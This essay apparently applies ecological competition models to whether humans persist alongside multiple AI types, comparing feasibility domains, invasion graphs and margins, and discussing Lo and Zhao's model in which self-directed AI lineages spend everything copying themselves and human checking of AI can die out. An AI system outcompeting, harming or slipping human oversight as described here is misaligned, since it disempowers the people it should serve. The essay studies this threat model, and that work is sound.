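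Suppose humans coexist with three AI types, and the growth rate of one type falls from 1 to 0.4. That type dies out, so the community of four is no longer feasible, but the long-run abundance of humans rises from 0.22 to 0.45. If the human growth rate instead rose above 2.5, humans would drive out every AI type, and the growth rates would again fall outside the feasibility domain.

The domain can even shrink when a change allows humans to survive. With five AI types, raising g from 0.2 to 0.6 turns human extinction into survival, but by Svirezhev and Logofet's measure it reduces the feasible share of growth rates from about 1 in 377 to about 1 in 36,000. The domain shrinks because the AI types have more trouble coexisting with one another, and that same difficulty protects humans.

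AI companies can release many versions of one model. If two versions compete fully with each other, the determinant of the interaction matrix is zero and the feasibility domain has no volume. The human invasion growth rate is unaffected, because the two versions together reach only the abundance that one would reach alone. A one-species measure is therefore less sensitive to how an analyst divides AI systems into types, as long as the competition coefficients between them are right.

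The structural fitness difference, θ, doesn't show whether humans persist either, because it describes the whole community. In the illustrative model, humans disappear as the number of AI types increases from three to five, but the rise in θ from 4.7 to 6.7 degrees doesn't reveal this.

Ecologists have developed several measures that still use the geometry of the domain but apply to a single species. *The distribution of distances to the edge of species coexistence* (Desallais, Loreau and Arnoldi, 2025) studies the smallest change in growth rates that would make a community lose a species. *How environmental perturbations affect coexistence* (De Laender, 2024), a commentary on that work, explains that the size of the domain is not enough, because a long, thin domain can be large while every point in it is close to an edge.

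With three AI types, the growth rates in the illustrative model are 3.7 degrees from the edge at which humans disappear and 14.8 degrees from the edge at which any one AI type disappears. The smallest change that would remove humans lowers their growth rate by 0.115 and raises each AI type's by 0.033. This combined change is smaller than the 0.14 fall needed if only the human rate changed, so a test that varies one growth rate at a time slightly overstates the margin.

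Allen-Perkins and colleagues define an exclusion probability that does not depend on current growth rates. By this measure, when there are two AI types, humans have a 41% chance of being excluded first, compared with about 30% for each AI type. For each species, Desallais and colleagues calculate how much pressure the rest of the community puts on it and approximate how close it is to being lost. These two quantities are correlated, but not perfectly.

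A third kind of measure avoids estimating coefficients. *Dispersal diversity buffers species vulnerability to local extinction* (Bernardi, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) defines a species' vulnerability as its distance from the threshold at which competitors exclude it, and estimates it from maps of where each tree grows in forest plots in Panama, Malaysia and Michigan. Vulnerability depends on every species in the community, so the same tree species can be safe in one forest and at risk in another, and its abundance alone doesn't predict its vulnerability. When fitted to half of each plot, the model predicted well how much space each species occupied in the other half.

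Applying this approach to humans would require a comparable map of people and AI systems across many regions or industries. Forests change slowly, but AI use is growing fast, so a snapshot of it is a poor guide to where it will settle. Bernardi and colleagues' model also covers only competition for space, and humans and AI systems might compete for other things too. Its definition of vulnerability is the part worth copying, because it applies to one species but depends on the whole community.

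### Persisting and faring well

With three AI types, humans pass the invasion test and settle at 0.22 of the abundance they would have alone. They make up 10% of total abundance, compared with 50% when there is one AI type. If abundance stands for people, the human population is about four fifths smaller than it would be without AI. If it stands for spending power, the outcome is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment. Under either interpretation, humans still pass a test of persistence.

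The structural approach can also test whether human abundance stays above a chosen floor, not just above zero. For a floor of 0.5, the human growth rate must be at least 0.82 with one AI type, 1.19 with three and 1.39 with five, so a growth rate of 1 is enough only in the first case. The choice of floor is a value judgement that can't be derived from ecology. The invasion growth rate is less suited to this test because it describes recovery from near-extinction, not the level at which the recovery stops.

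### What each formulation requires

| Formulation | What it requires | Uncertain or changing parameters | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise test | Effects between humans and each AI type | Easy to repeat with new values | Finds humans safe among any number of AI types |
| Stabilization A | Invasion growth rates of humans and every AI type | Errors in the human rate barely show in the average | Stays positive when humans die out |
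| Invasion graph | All growth rates and coefficients | One verdict for each set of values | Small errors can reverse an arrow, and the list of AI types is fixed |
| Feasibility domain | All coefficients | Covers every growth rate at once, for fixed coefficients | Treats the loss of any AI type as a failure |
| Human margin | All growth rates and coefficients | Shows how much change humans can absorb | Hides low human abundance and can miss other end states |

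The pairwise test needs the least data because it ignores the effects of AI types on one another, but those effects decide the outcome. The full matrix for humans and five AI types has 30 coefficients between different parties, and for twenty AI types it has 420. Nobody has measured any of them. Saavedra and colleagues describe fitting a competition model to field data as labour-intensive even for plants grown in a garden.

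In the illustrative model, humans persist as long as the total abundance of AI stays below 2.5, whatever the mix of types. A forecast of how much electricity, land and other shared resources all AI systems together will use once their growth levels off could therefore replace most of the matrix when assessing whether humans persist. The forecast has to cover a world in which humans are already rare, which nobody has observed. Armitage found the same weakness in the rainfall experiment on annual plants.

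The verdict can also reflect uncertainty in the coefficients. Suppose an analyst thinks h is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, and g anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The averages, 0.4 and 0.2, are the values in the illustrative model.

| AI types | Verdict at the average values | Chance that humans persist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persist | 100% |
| 2 | Persist | 100% |
| 3 | Persist | 81% |
| 4 | On the boundary | 50% |
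| 5 | Die out | 31% |

With three AI types, humans survive under the best-guess values but go extinct under about a fifth of the plausible values. With five, humans are predicted to go extinct, but that prediction has almost a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A single invasion graph drawn from the average values would not show this uncertainty. Drawing the graph for many sets of values would show it, and amounts to measuring the range of conditions in which humans persist.

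Changing parameters are harder to handle than uncertain ones. The feasibility domain holds the interaction coefficients fixed, but for AI they will probably change as technology, prices and laws do. With three AI types, humans die out if h rises from 0.40 to 0.47 or if g falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even if no growth rate changes. Ecological data help little in predicting the direction of change. *Time-varying ecological interactions characterise equilibrium and stability* reports that the asymmetry of the domain stayed constant in three datasets as the environment changed. In two others it varied with rainfall, following a U-shaped curve in one and an inverted U in the other.

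Reading the invasion graph as a history of arrivals requires three assumptions, which Spaak and Schreiber state: a fixed pool of species, newcomers that arrive in tiny numbers, and enough time between arrivals for the community to settle. AI development violates all three. Companies keep inventing new types of AI, can start thousands of copies on the first day, and release the next AI model long before the economy has adjusted to the last. The prediction of the final community can still hold in the illustrative model, which has a single end state. In a model with several end states, arrivals in large numbers and quick succession could lead to a different one.

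The illustrative model is also unusually well behaved because its effects are symmetric. *Extinctions as a vestige of instability* (2024) notes that large communities with asymmetric interactions can enter a chaotic phase, in which abundances never settle. Humans and AI systems are unlikely to affect each other equally. A chaotic community has no steady state from which to measure a margin, so an average growth rate over time would have to be used instead.

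### The ranking and the case against it

These comparisons support the following order:

1. the range of conditions in which humans persist, with the distance to its edge;
2. the invasion graph;
3. the feasibility domain for all species;
4. the pairwise test;
5. A alone.

The human margin ranks first because a single verdict is not very useful when every input is a guess. It also shows what would change the outcome, such as the strength of competition among AI types. The feasibility domain covers a wide range of growth rates but ranks below the invasion graph because it measures the survival of the wrong group. The pairwise test is at least about humans and can identify an AI type that is dangerous by itself. A ranks last because it rises when AI types succeed.

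Someone who prefers the invasion graph could object that the margin depends on the graph, because solving the equations for an equilibrium that includes humans doesn't show whether other end states exist. In the earlier three-species example, all three species could coexist at a stable equilibrium, but one of them alone could also keep the other two out. A margin calculated at the shared equilibrium would have missed that. The graph would also correctly handle AI systems that can't maintain themselves without people. No set of those AI types can exist without humans, so nothing on the graph can keep humans out.

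This objection is right about the method. An analyst should use the graph, or simulations from present-day conditions, to find which end states are possible, and then measure how far humans are from being lost in each. But the objection doesn't change the order, because the graph alone doesn't show whether a 5% error would reverse the answer.

A stronger objection is that all of these models hold fixed how AI systems treat people, which is the factor that matters most. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) let natural selection determine it. In their model, an aligned AI system uses some of its resources to help humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. AI systems that share weights and infrastructure can fail together, and humans help restore them. If people favour the systems that have helped them, selection favours AI lineages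 that devote some of their activity to helping.

Humans survive in the long run only if that share is large enough. When AI can outgrow humans without human help, the required share is

(β₋ − γ/Λ)/(β₊ + β₋)

Here β₊ is how strongly helpful AI activity raises human growth, β₋ is how strongly self-directed AI activity lowers it, γ is human growth without AI, and Λ is the greatest influence AI activity can have. If β₊ and β₋ are both 1 and γ/Λ is 0.2, then 40% of AI activity must be helpful for humans to persist.

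Selection may favour some helpful AI behaviour, but not enough for humans to persist. For one of their figures, Lo and Zhao use a 2% chance of a shared failure per AI generation and a cost of alignment of 0.10. With these values, selection favours helpful behaviour only if people direct their support to aligned systems with at least 86% accuracy, where 50% is chance. If humans need a tenth of AI activity to be helpful, the accuracy must be at least 92%. Even with perfect accuracy, only 20% of AI activity would be helpful, so a requirement of 40% could not be met.

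The required accuracy also rises as AI systems become better at restoring themselves. A growing AI population can spread a limited supply of human help so thinly that selection stops favouring helpful behaviour. Human behaviour can also cause problems. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, people who check on it do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out. In Lotka–Volterra terms, all of these raise h without changing the number of AI types or any growth rate, so someone watching only the growth-rate margin would miss them.

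Lo and Zhao's results are strong evidence against treating the interaction matrix as given, but weaker evidence against the frame. Their test for survival also uses a one-species threshold. It checks whether conditions are on the safe side for humans, not whether every AI lineage lasts. They also find that if AI systems rely entirely on people to recover from failures, human numbers can't fall to zero, which agrees with what the invasion graph implies for dependent AI.

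Their model is also limited because it simplifies human growth and omits competition for particular resources such as land or electricity, so it can't replace the condition on h and g. But it does change how to measure the distance to the boundary of human persistence, which is better measured in h if AI behaviour towards people can shift faster than growth rates do. With three AI types, a 17% rise in the harm each does to people is enough to cross that boundary.
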